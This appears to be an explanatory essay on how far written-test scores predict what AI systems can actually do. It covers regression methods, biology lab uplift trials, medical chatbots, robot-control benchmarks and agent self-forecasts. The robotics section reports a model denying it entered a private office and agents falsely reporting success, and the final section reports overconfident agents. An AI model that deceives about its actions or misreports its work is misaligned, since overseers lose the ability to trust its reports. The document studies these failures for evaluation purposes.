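| E | 95% | 55% | 50% |

Question scores overestimate task scores by 52 points on average. Subtracting 52 from every question score would not work well either, because the gap is 58 points for B and 40 for E.

A regression corrects the level by using systems whose scores on both tests are known. The simplest version draws the straight line with the smallest total squared error. Its slope is the sum of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) divided by the sum of (x − x̄)², where x is the question score, y is the task score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, 79 and 27.4. Here the slope is 1142/820, or about 1.393, and the line is

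predicted task score = 1.393 × question score − 82.6

The average error is now 3.8 points, but this is optimistic because the line was fitted to the same five systems. Predicting each system's task score from a line fitted to the other four gives an average error of 7.0 points. For E, this method predicts 44%, which is 11 points too low.

The line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, because the true relation curves upwards. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) uses an S-shaped curve instead:

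predicted task score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × question score))

This curve cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and it allows for a slow start followed by a rapid rise. When fitted to A, B, C and D, it predicts 52% for E, much closer to the true 55%. The paper used three summary measures of seven benchmarks instead of a single question score. It fitted the curve to weaker models and accurately predicted how GPT-4 would score on two collections of agent tasks and how Claude 2 would score on one of them. The programming benchmark HumanEval had a large weight in both collections. These results are encouraging, but they are only three predictions about two models.

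### How PACE predicts a model's task score

PACE, the method developed by Song and colleagues, uses individual questions where the example above uses a benchmark's total. They took 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and collected their scores on more than 40,000 items from 19 non-agentic benchmarks. They also had each model's score on four agent benchmarks, all run in the same scaffold, OpenHands. For each agent benchmark, the method then works as follows:

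1. Set one model aside and use the other 13 for the next two steps.
2. Choose 100 items. Some are the items on which the models' results agree best with their ranking on the agent benchmark. An item that the better agents tend to fail can also qualify, since it is just as informative. For the rest, the method multiplies this agreement by the item's leverage, a measure of how much the item contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of scores.
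3. Fit a regression that predicts the agent score from a weighted sum of the item scores. Each agent score comes from at most a few hundred tasks and is partly luck, so the method repeatedly draws random samples of the tasks and fits all the resulting scores together.
4. Apply the weights to the model that was set aside and compare the prediction with its real score.

Song and colleagues did this for each of the 14 models in turn. They also trained a version that only picks the better of two models.

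| Agent benchmark | Average error | Rank correlation | Better of two models picked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions that require tools) | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (software problems with images) | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench (writing tests that expose a bug) | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 points | 0.81 | 84% |

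These are good results at less than 1% of the cost of running the agents. They are also harder to explain by release date than Epoch AI's correlations, since all the models came out within about eight months. Song and colleagues used about as few models as Qin and colleagues, with release dates about as close together, so the choice of items probably explains much of the difference in results. A benchmark's total score includes thousands of questions that every good model gets right, whereas PACE keeps the questions on which the models differ.

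The smallest error in the table, on SWE-bench Verified, is less impressive because the 14 models had similar scores on that benchmark, so a method could predict their scores closely while ranking them poorly. Song and colleagues also tried Lasso, a standard method that chooses the items and the weights in a single step. It reproduced the scores of the models it was fitted to almost exactly. For models it had not seen, its average error was just 2.8 points, but its rank correlation was only 0.15. PACE's rank correlation of 0.67 is uncertain too, because with 14 models the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Without the repeated sampling in step 3, the correlation was 0.39.

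SWE-bench Verified involves only text, yet 63 of the 100 items chosen to predict its scores came from two benchmarks of visual puzzles and web pages. Song and colleagues explain that these items separate the leading models best, while nearly all the models can handle the basic programming questions. Chance could also explain the result. With 13 models and more than 40,000 candidate items, a few hundred items with no real connection to software repair could still match the models' ranking closely. Testing the same 100 items on the next ten models released would show which explanation is right.

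PACE is also weak evidence that pure question answering predicts execution, because many of its items are closer to agent work than an exam is. In some, the model must write a program, which is then run against tests, or produce a correctly formatted tool call. For SWT-bench, 56 of the 100 items came from PlanBench, which tests planning. Using only questions about facts might give much worse predictions.

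The method predicts a benchmark score, which reflects any flaws in the benchmark and is only an indirect measure of success in a real job. Chen and colleagues compared the change in benchmark scores from one model to another with the change in users' ratings, across several kinds of programming work. The correlation between the two changes was 0.66 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, but −0.11 from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5. Both figures come from very few comparisons, but each additional step still weakens a prediction. If questions correlate at 0.8 with a benchmark, the benchmark correlates at 0.7 with usefulness at work, and the questions are related to usefulness only through the benchmark, then the questions correlate with usefulness at only 0.56.

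### When the correction goes out of date

A regression fitted to one set of models may not hold for the next generation. In the invented example, the straight line predicts a task score of 57% for a system that answers every question correctly, and the S-shaped curve, fitted to all five systems, predicts 64%. If a later agent completes 75% of the tasks, neither formula can predict that score, because question scores cannot go above 100%. The tester then has to use harder questions and fit the regression again.

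The correction can also fail well below the ceiling. If a developer trains its next model on large numbers of software tasks, the model may complete many more of them while its question score stays the same, and the old line will predict too low a task score. A new scaffold can cause the same error by raising task scores many points without changing any answers. If a developer trains on the questions themselves, the line will predict too high a score. Song and colleagues warn that this could happen to PACE once its 100 items are widely known, and they suggest keeping the items private or changing them regularly. They also recommend updating the set of known models as new ones appear.

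*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) shows that such predictions can fail for stronger models. It tested methods that estimate a model's full benchmark score from a tenth of the benchmark's questions, which should be easier than predicting task scores from question-answering scores. When the methods learned from weaker models and predicted the scores of the top 30%, all but one did worse than averaging the model's scores on a random sample of questions. The exception, AIPW, corrects its predictions using the new model's real answers to a random sample of questions.

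A tester can apply the same idea to agents by running each new model on a small random sample of the real tasks and comparing the result with the prediction. With 50 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 7 points. The tester would usually detect a 20-point error in the prediction, but could not distinguish a 5-point error from chance.

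## Written knowledge and practical skill in laboratories, clinics and robots

Testing an agent on 50 real tasks is practical for refunds but much harder for tasks that involve laboratory work, patients or a moving machine, so people who judge AI systems in these fields rely heavily on written tests. Written scores leave out different things depending on who carries out the task. In a laboratory, a person usually handles the equipment and the model only advises, so the result also depends on the person's skill and on how well the two communicate. In medicine, a model may advise a patient, or may itself decide what to ask and which medical tests to order. In robotics, the model's output moves the machine, either directly or through a second model trained to control movement.

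### Written biology tests and work at the bench

By 2025, language models were beating specialists on written questions about laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published that April, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities.

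That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether such models help beginners do the work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that model stages in making a virus. The staff taught safety but not the techniques, and those who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

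The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | .759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | .059 |
| Growing cells, participants who attended regularly | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | .025 |

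The models made no significant difference to the main outcome. The last row shows the only significant difference in success on a single task. Four such tasks followed a basic exercise in measuring liquids. If the four were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about one time in ten. But the people with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier, so the benefit on this task may well be real.

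The main result is very uncertain because so few people succeeded. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models could have cut success from 6.6% to about 1.6% or raised it to about 17%. The team chose the number of participants expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed. A new trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

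Hong, Kleinman and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in an analysis they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who completed the step was higher in the model group. The models apparently helped people start the work and get further, but seldom helped them finish.

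The participants' records suggest some reasons. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong answers, and a beginner may not know enough to notice. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded a picture to a model. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn some hand skills more easily by watching than by reading.

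Beginners gain much more from models when the task itself is written. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared beginners with and without models on eight sets of written biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models working alone often scored higher than the beginners who used them.

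The 4.16 and the 1.4 are not directly comparable. More than half of the internet group in the laboratory trial succeeded at growing cells, so no form of help could have multiplied that rate by more than 1.8, but on the three core tasks together the rate could have risen fifteen-fold. The difference probably also reflects how people use a model in each setting. Someone with a written problem can give it to the model and copy the answer, while a beginner in the laboratory has no written problem and must notice that something looks wrong before asking about it.

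The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported more positive findings in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). People without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus when they had a language model as when they had only the internet. The institute also reported that beginners with a model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. The fivefold figure concerns written plans, so it agrees with Zhang's result and does not contradict the laboratory trial. The laboratory successes are harder to interpret because some beginners also succeed without a model.

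### What these results imply for risk thresholds

AI companies set thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each defined a biological threshold as the point at which a model could substantially help people with basic technical training make a weapon. This definition concerns what people can do with a model's help, but much of the evidence about whether a model has reached the threshold comes from written tests.

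A threshold set at expert performance on written virology questions would have classed o3 as dangerous in April 2025. A few months later, the laboratory trial found that o3 and similar models gave beginners no large benefit, so that threshold would probably have overstated what those models enabled beginners to do. A threshold based on written plans, like those in the UK institute's study, accounts for whether people can get useful answers from the model, but it leaves out the laboratory work, where most participants in the trial failed.

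However, the trial would be a poor basis for declaring models safe. Its confidence interval includes a more than twofold increase in success, and even a small increase could matter if many people tried. The participants were beginners, while someone with laboratory training could recognise a model's mistakes and already has the hand skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. They published in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and companies have since released much stronger models. On the other hand, the work was easier than a real project because the team had separated it into distinct tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials.

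Written tests take far less time than an eight-week trial, so a company could strengthen safeguards in response to a high score while it runs a laboratory study. This would sometimes restrict a model unnecessarily. But if the company waited for a statistically significant result from a trial as small as this one, it could easily miss a doubling of the success rate.

### Where patients and chatbots lose the diagnosis

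Conversation is also a weak point when members of the public ask a model about their health. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in medical situations, such as being a 20-year-old student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

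The researchers also gave each model the full description and asked it the same questions directly. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using the models.

The conversations show where the information was lost:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full description | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right course of action when given the full description |
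|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

About 26 percentage points of the drop occurred because the models did not mention a relevant condition in conversation, partly because participants left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. When two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

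At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions. Part of the drop occurred because a shorter list is less likely to include a relevant condition.

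Better communication would have helped people less in choosing what to do. Even with the full description, the models chose the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

Exam questions did not reveal these problems. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions on the same conditions from the medical exam collection MedQA and compared each model's score with its users' results in each situation. The two were largely unrelated, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The team then replaced the participants with language models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which situations real people would find difficult. With only ten situations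 per model, the study could have missed a moderate relation. But the simulated patients clearly behaved differently from people. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and situation, all ten of them chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly.

The study used models from 2024 and healthy people playing patients. A frightened patient might describe symptoms better or worse than a volunteer who has just read about them. Newer models may also ask for missing information more often. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models will close the gap or only score higher when tested alone.

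### A system that asks the questions itself

Because patients may not know which symptoms matter, doctors ask questions, order tests and revise their ideas as results arrive. Microsoft built the MAI-DxO system to do the same. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a study in *Science* that October, the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

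*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the method, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system or physician starts with a summary of two or three sentences and may then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. Another model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A diagnosis counts as correct if it scores 4 or above, which means the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the true diagnosis.

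MAI-DxO is a scaffold that has an ordinary language model play five doctors with different jobs. For example, one keeps a list of the most likely diseases, another argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests that would reveal little. With o3 as the underlying model, the system was right in 79.9% of cases at an average cost of $2,397 in tests and visits. o3 alone was right in 78.6% at an average cost of $7,850, so the scaffold mainly saved money in this configuration. A more expensive configuration of the scaffold reached 85.5%.

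GPT-4o, one of the models in Bean and colleagues' study, was right in 49.3% of these cases without the scaffold. People who consulted GPT-4o about much more common conditions named a relevant condition in about a third of cases or fewer. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the scoring and the cases differ, but they suggest that a model can do much better when it chooses the questions and gives the final answer itself.

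The gatekeeper also makes the task easier than a real consultation. It answers clearly, in medical language, and does not forget symptoms or misunderstand questions as a patient might. If the system orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. Physicians reviewed 508 of its answers and found problems in only eight, so it usually followed its instructions, but this does not show that real patients would give equally useful answers.

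The comparison with physicians also depends on the conditions. In the 2025 version, the physicians averaged 20%, but they had to work without search engines or other outside sources. The later figure of 36% is a fairer baseline, although general physicians would normally refer such patients to specialists. The cases were also unusual enough for a journal to publish, so they are weak evidence of how often the system would order needless tests for someone with a minor illness.

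Microsoft's test partly tests execution, because the system has to choose actions and respond to their results. But its final score depends on a written diagnosis, and nobody draws blood or treats a patient. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study does not establish any effect on patients' health and that a hospital study is planned.

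An OpenAI model had a smaller lead over physicians in another study of emergency diagnosis, in which it was given the patients' profiles and histories. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), the model's diagnosis was correct or nearly correct in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The cases, models and scoring all differed from Microsoft's, so comparing the two leads cannot show how much a system gains by choosing its own questions.

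### Language models in charge of robots

In 2025, robotics companies commonly split the control of a robot between two models. A language model planned what to do, and a vision-language-action model turned camera images and short instructions into joint movements. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested only the planning, using a small wheeled robot with no arms, whose software already handled obstacles and short routes. The language model had to find a delivery, work out which package contained butter, bring it to a colleague and wait until he had taken it.

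Each model attempted each of six tasks five times. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of its attempts. Three people who controlled the same robot through a web page, without knowing the building, averaged 95%. With 30 attempts per model, the standard error is about nine percentage points, so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but people clearly did better than the models.

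The task did not require skilled movement from the robot, so most of these failures had other causes. When the colleague had moved from his usual place, no model noticed and asked where he was. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and drove off six seconds later, before anyone could have taken it. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected that the butter was in a grocery bag, but it turned too far while trying to see the bag better, said it was lost and went back to its charger. It might have answered correctly if a written question had shown it a picture of the bag.

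Models have since improved a great deal and can now control much more complex bodies. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) gave models a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models controlled it by writing and running code. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times, kept its notes and code, and then made ten attempts in rooms it had not seen. The strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41.

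Success rates varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor belt. Those three tasks account for 30 of its 61 successes, and it succeeded in 31 of the other 70 attempts. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without knocking a package out of place. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

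Difficulty explains a large part of the laundry result, because cloth changes shape when the robot grips it, while piano keys stay where they are. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a gap between describing and doing than it seems, although these models could no doubt explain how to load a washing machine. People find both jobs easy with their own hands, but a fair baseline would have people control the same simulated robot through the same software, as Sharrock and colleagues did with theirs.

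In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) came closer to a matched test by presenting five Claude models with six everyday situations, first in writing and then with a simulated robot to control. The models nearly always behaved safely and honestly in the written version, but with the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 runs. The models did worse when they controlled the robot, unlike patients with apraxia, who usually do better once they have the tool in hand.

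The team designed the situations to provoke failures, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary use. It attributes many of the failures to the models misunderstanding their surroundings. A model can read in a written description that a toddler is present, but a model controlling a robot has to recognise the child in a camera image. The error with the knife may therefore be due more to poor vision than to a failure to act on a known rule. Poor vision does not explain the behaviour of Claude Fable 5.1, which denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs although it knew or suspected that it had.

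Robots' reports can also be wrong without any sign of dishonesty. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) tested agents on household tasks in a simulation. They made the tasks easier by describing the surroundings in words and attaching an object to the robot's arm whenever it came close enough. The agents could plan and complete tasks, but the researchers checked where the objects were and found that the agents sometimes reported success when they had failed.

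### What a specialised motor model adds

The case for using a separate model to control movement is strongest in skilled handling. In October 2026, four general models controlled simulated robots through the same scaffold in a test called RoboColiseum. According to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, they beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space. But all four did worse than the specialised model Paimon on tasks that needed complex movements, such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score of the four, 76.28%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 75.99%.

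In one RoboColiseum task, a general model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When given a hint to hold the pot by the handles, it lifted it with both hands, so it could evidently make the movement. It might also have answered correctly if asked how to hold a pot, in which case it had the knowledge but did not use it. A motor model that has learned from many examples of people or robots lifting pots may choose a suitable grip without being told.

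Motor models are also likely to be faster, because they are built to produce movements continuously. A language model that stops to reason between movements is too slow for many jobs. In one part of the test, GPT-6 Astra averaged 32.5 minutes with its full set of aids. When the researchers removed the feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, the average rose to 58.3 minutes and success fell from 90% to 80%.

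General models may soon be able to control robots without a motor model, at least for some tasks. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a test that Toloka, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, ran on a real two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot directly from visual input and succeeded in 90% of attempts at a task that involved choosing the right object, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. When Astra instead chose from a menu of preset movements described in words, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at an easier task. Each attempt with direct control cost about $5, and the team had to adjust the set-up to allow for the model's delays.

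Toropov's result suggests that a poor connection between a language model and a robot can prevent the model from using some of its abilities. A motor model that accepts only short instructions could cause the same problem when a task depends on details they leave out. Training for robotics also does not guarantee better planning. In Butter-Bench, Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained to reason about physical tasks, scored 27%, while the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40%.

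A tester could measure what a motor model adds by running one language model on one robot with and without it, using the same tasks and time limit. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) used a related design in *Claude plays robotics*, giving language models several kinds of control over each robot, from direct motor commands to higher-level instructions. If a model fails to fold laundry with motor commands but succeeds when it can request a grip or a fold, its main weakness is in movement. If it fails both ways, a better motor model would probably not be enough.

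## When systems do more than they can explain, and the limits of the apraxia comparison

Most studies of the gap between knowing and doing look for systems that explain a job well and then do it badly. Patient LS had the opposite problem. She could mime using tools but failed questions about how people handle them. AI systems can also do things that they describe wrongly or judge badly, and in those cases a written test understates what they can do.

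### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time, adds 36 and 59. The units inside a language model are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things, so the team trained a second network to imitate the model's layers. Its units, called features, tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as numbers ending in 6. The team then mapped which features influenced which others in producing the answer.

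The map showed two routes working in parallel, with no step that corresponds to carrying a 1. One route estimates the total, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get roughly 92. The other works out only the last digit. It has features for particular pairs of final digits, like entries in a times table, and the feature for 6 and 9 indicates a total ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate within five of the right answer is enough to pick out 95.

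The map was of an imitation of the model and might not be accurate for the model itself, so the team also altered features inside the original model. When they suppressed the feature for 6 and 9 and activated one for a different pair of digits, the last digit of the answer changed to match the new pair. The same feature was active in text with no visible sum, such as a list of citations where the model had to work out a year from a journal's volume number.

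When the team asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations but learned to add through whatever internal changes made its predictions more accurate. Zhang's architectural argument starts from a similar separation, although in Lindsey and colleagues' example the model got the sum right.

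The model's reply would get full marks as an explanation of how to add 36 and 59, and is wrong only as a report of what the model did. The study is therefore a weaker counterpart to LS than it first seems. LS lacked knowledge she needed to answer the questions, whereas the model could explain the school method but misreported its own. Healthy people make this kind of mistake too. "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason.

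The finding concerns one model and short sums that it answered without showing its work. If a model writes out a column addition digit by digit, each digit feeds into the next, so the explanation becomes part of the calculation. The team also said the tracing method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Fixing failures and judging proposals

A broader contrast comes from AI safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that retrained small open models to stop ten specified failures, such as lying under pressure or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw the model's scores on several benchmarks and tried again.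 They could also read one another's results and extend one another's code.

A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method got zero overall if it brought no improvement on just one benchmark. A method also had to leave the model's general abilities intact.

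For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety developed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Each researcher spent up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports scores of 85% for the agents and 20% for the researchers. Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which they chose their own direction.

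Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct contest, because the human researchers could not test their ideas and revise them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. A researcher who saw that an idea had fallen short on one benchmark could probably have improved it on the next attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of three points, the best would look about eight points better than it was. The agents' methods did improve a hidden benchmark for all ten failures, so the fixes were not just luck.

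Models did much worse when they had to judge research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked them which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, and the team estimates that other researchers would agree with them on 77%. Random guessing on 92 pairs has a standard error of about five points, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general agent benchmarks.

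The human figure depends heavily on how the team collected the preferences. Four researchers rated each set of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. Before the discussion, agreement was 53%, hardly better than chance. It rose to 68% for revised ratings that the researchers were highly confident in, and to 77% when the team kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. The models had no such discussion. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another participant calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

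Together, the two studies suggest that AI systems can do research that they cannot judge, but they are much weaker evidence for this than a matched test would be. They used different models and subject matter, and they compared the models with people in different ways. The agents fixing failures had a numerical target and about 150 attempts, while a model taking TASTE gave one opinion, which the team marked against human preferences.

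*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) uses a task that falls between explaining a procedure and carrying it out. The model designs experiments on a fixed research problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model draws conclusions and designs the next ones. Performance depends on how much computation the experiments need. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it matched the score of the best expert on each task with about 43% of the computation.

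| Test | What the model does | Feedback during the work | Standard for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated researchers | Invents methods and trains models with them | Benchmark scores after each attempt | Measured change in the model's behaviour |
| TasteVal | Designs experiments for another agent to run | Results of each experiment | Measured score on the research problem |
| TASTE | Chooses between two written proposals | None | Agreement with researchers' preferences |

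Sherburn's result suggests that models' judgement about research is not always poor, and that feedback and a measurable goal may explain part of the difference. It does not establish what goes wrong in TASTE, because TasteVal supplies the problem, whereas judging a proposal includes deciding whether its problem deserves attention.

A tester could build a closer match from the agents' own work. Before each training run, an agent ranked a few candidate methods and tried its favourite. If the tester also trained models with the rejected candidates, the results would show whether the agent could tell in advance which method was better. An agent that ranked the methods no better than chance, yet still found good ones after 150 attempts, would have needed that search to succeed. This would be a clear case of doing more than it could judge in words.

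### What a written question leaves out

An agent that rarely guesses right can still succeed by trying many times. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of proposing a method that works. On a written test with one answer per question, it scores 2%. If it makes 150 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. But the agent must also be able to recognise which attempt worked. It can do this when a benchmark measures each method, but a company has no equivalent way to find out which of 150 strategies will succeed in five years.

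Even during a single attempt at a task, an agent can get more help than it can when answering a question. It can search for a fact it does not remember, run a program to do the arithmetic, or use an error message to work out what to fix. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that models increasingly learn while they are in use, as well as during training, and a test that ends after one answer gives them no chance to do so.

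Written tests can also understate ability because they require language. Mahowald and colleagues describe people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all ability to produce or understand language. These people can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about causes, but they would score close to zero on a written exam in any of these. A skill can therefore survive without the language to describe it, although this does not show that language models have such skills.

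Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy found a milder version of the problem in *Prompting Is Not a Substitute for Probability Measurements in Large Language Models* (2023). A tester can check a model's grammar by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two sentences, or by asking it which sentence is better. The models' answers were generally less accurate than their probabilities. In some cases a model gave the better sentence a higher probability but chose the other one when asked, much as many fluent speakers cannot say what is wrong with a sentence they would never use.

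In *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf use results of this kind to argue, like Firestone, that a model may fail because the test makes an extra demand, in this case commenting on a sentence instead of using it. Testers would look for such a demand if a person had failed. The argument's weakness is that a determined defender of a model can nearly always suggest another extra demand. It becomes useful when someone removes the demand and the score rises, as happened when Hu and Levy stopped asking models for verbal judgements.

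### Forecasts of success

We can directly test a system's self-knowledge by asking whether it will succeed and then letting it try. So far, such forecasts have mostly been too optimistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 software problems that typically required changes to several files. Other agents built on the same models then estimated the chance of success at different stages. These agents could read the files but not run the code.

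| Model | Problems solved | Average forecast three-quarters of the way through | Average forecast on seeing the finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 17% | 61% |

Claude's forecast three-quarters of the way through is the only one below the true rate. A quarter of the way through, the forecast was 58%, and it then fell nearly as much on the problems the model failed as on those it solved. The drop therefore reflected a general loss of confidence, and the user could learn little from it about which patches would work.

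If GPT-5.2-Codex had forecast a 35% chance of success for every problem, its average would have been exactly right, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone decide which patches to check. AUROC measures how well forecasts separate successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The three models scored between 0.51 and 0.58 after seeing the patch, and slightly higher, between 0.53 and 0.64, before any work had begun. The differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch may reassure an agent that would otherwise have thought about how hard the problem was.

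Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs made its forecasts less optimistic. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line patch for a library catalogue an 85% chance of success. A reviewer told to find faults noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the patch 25%. The patch failed. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered forecasts for good and bad patches by about the same amount, which a user could have done by subtracting a fixed number from every forecast.

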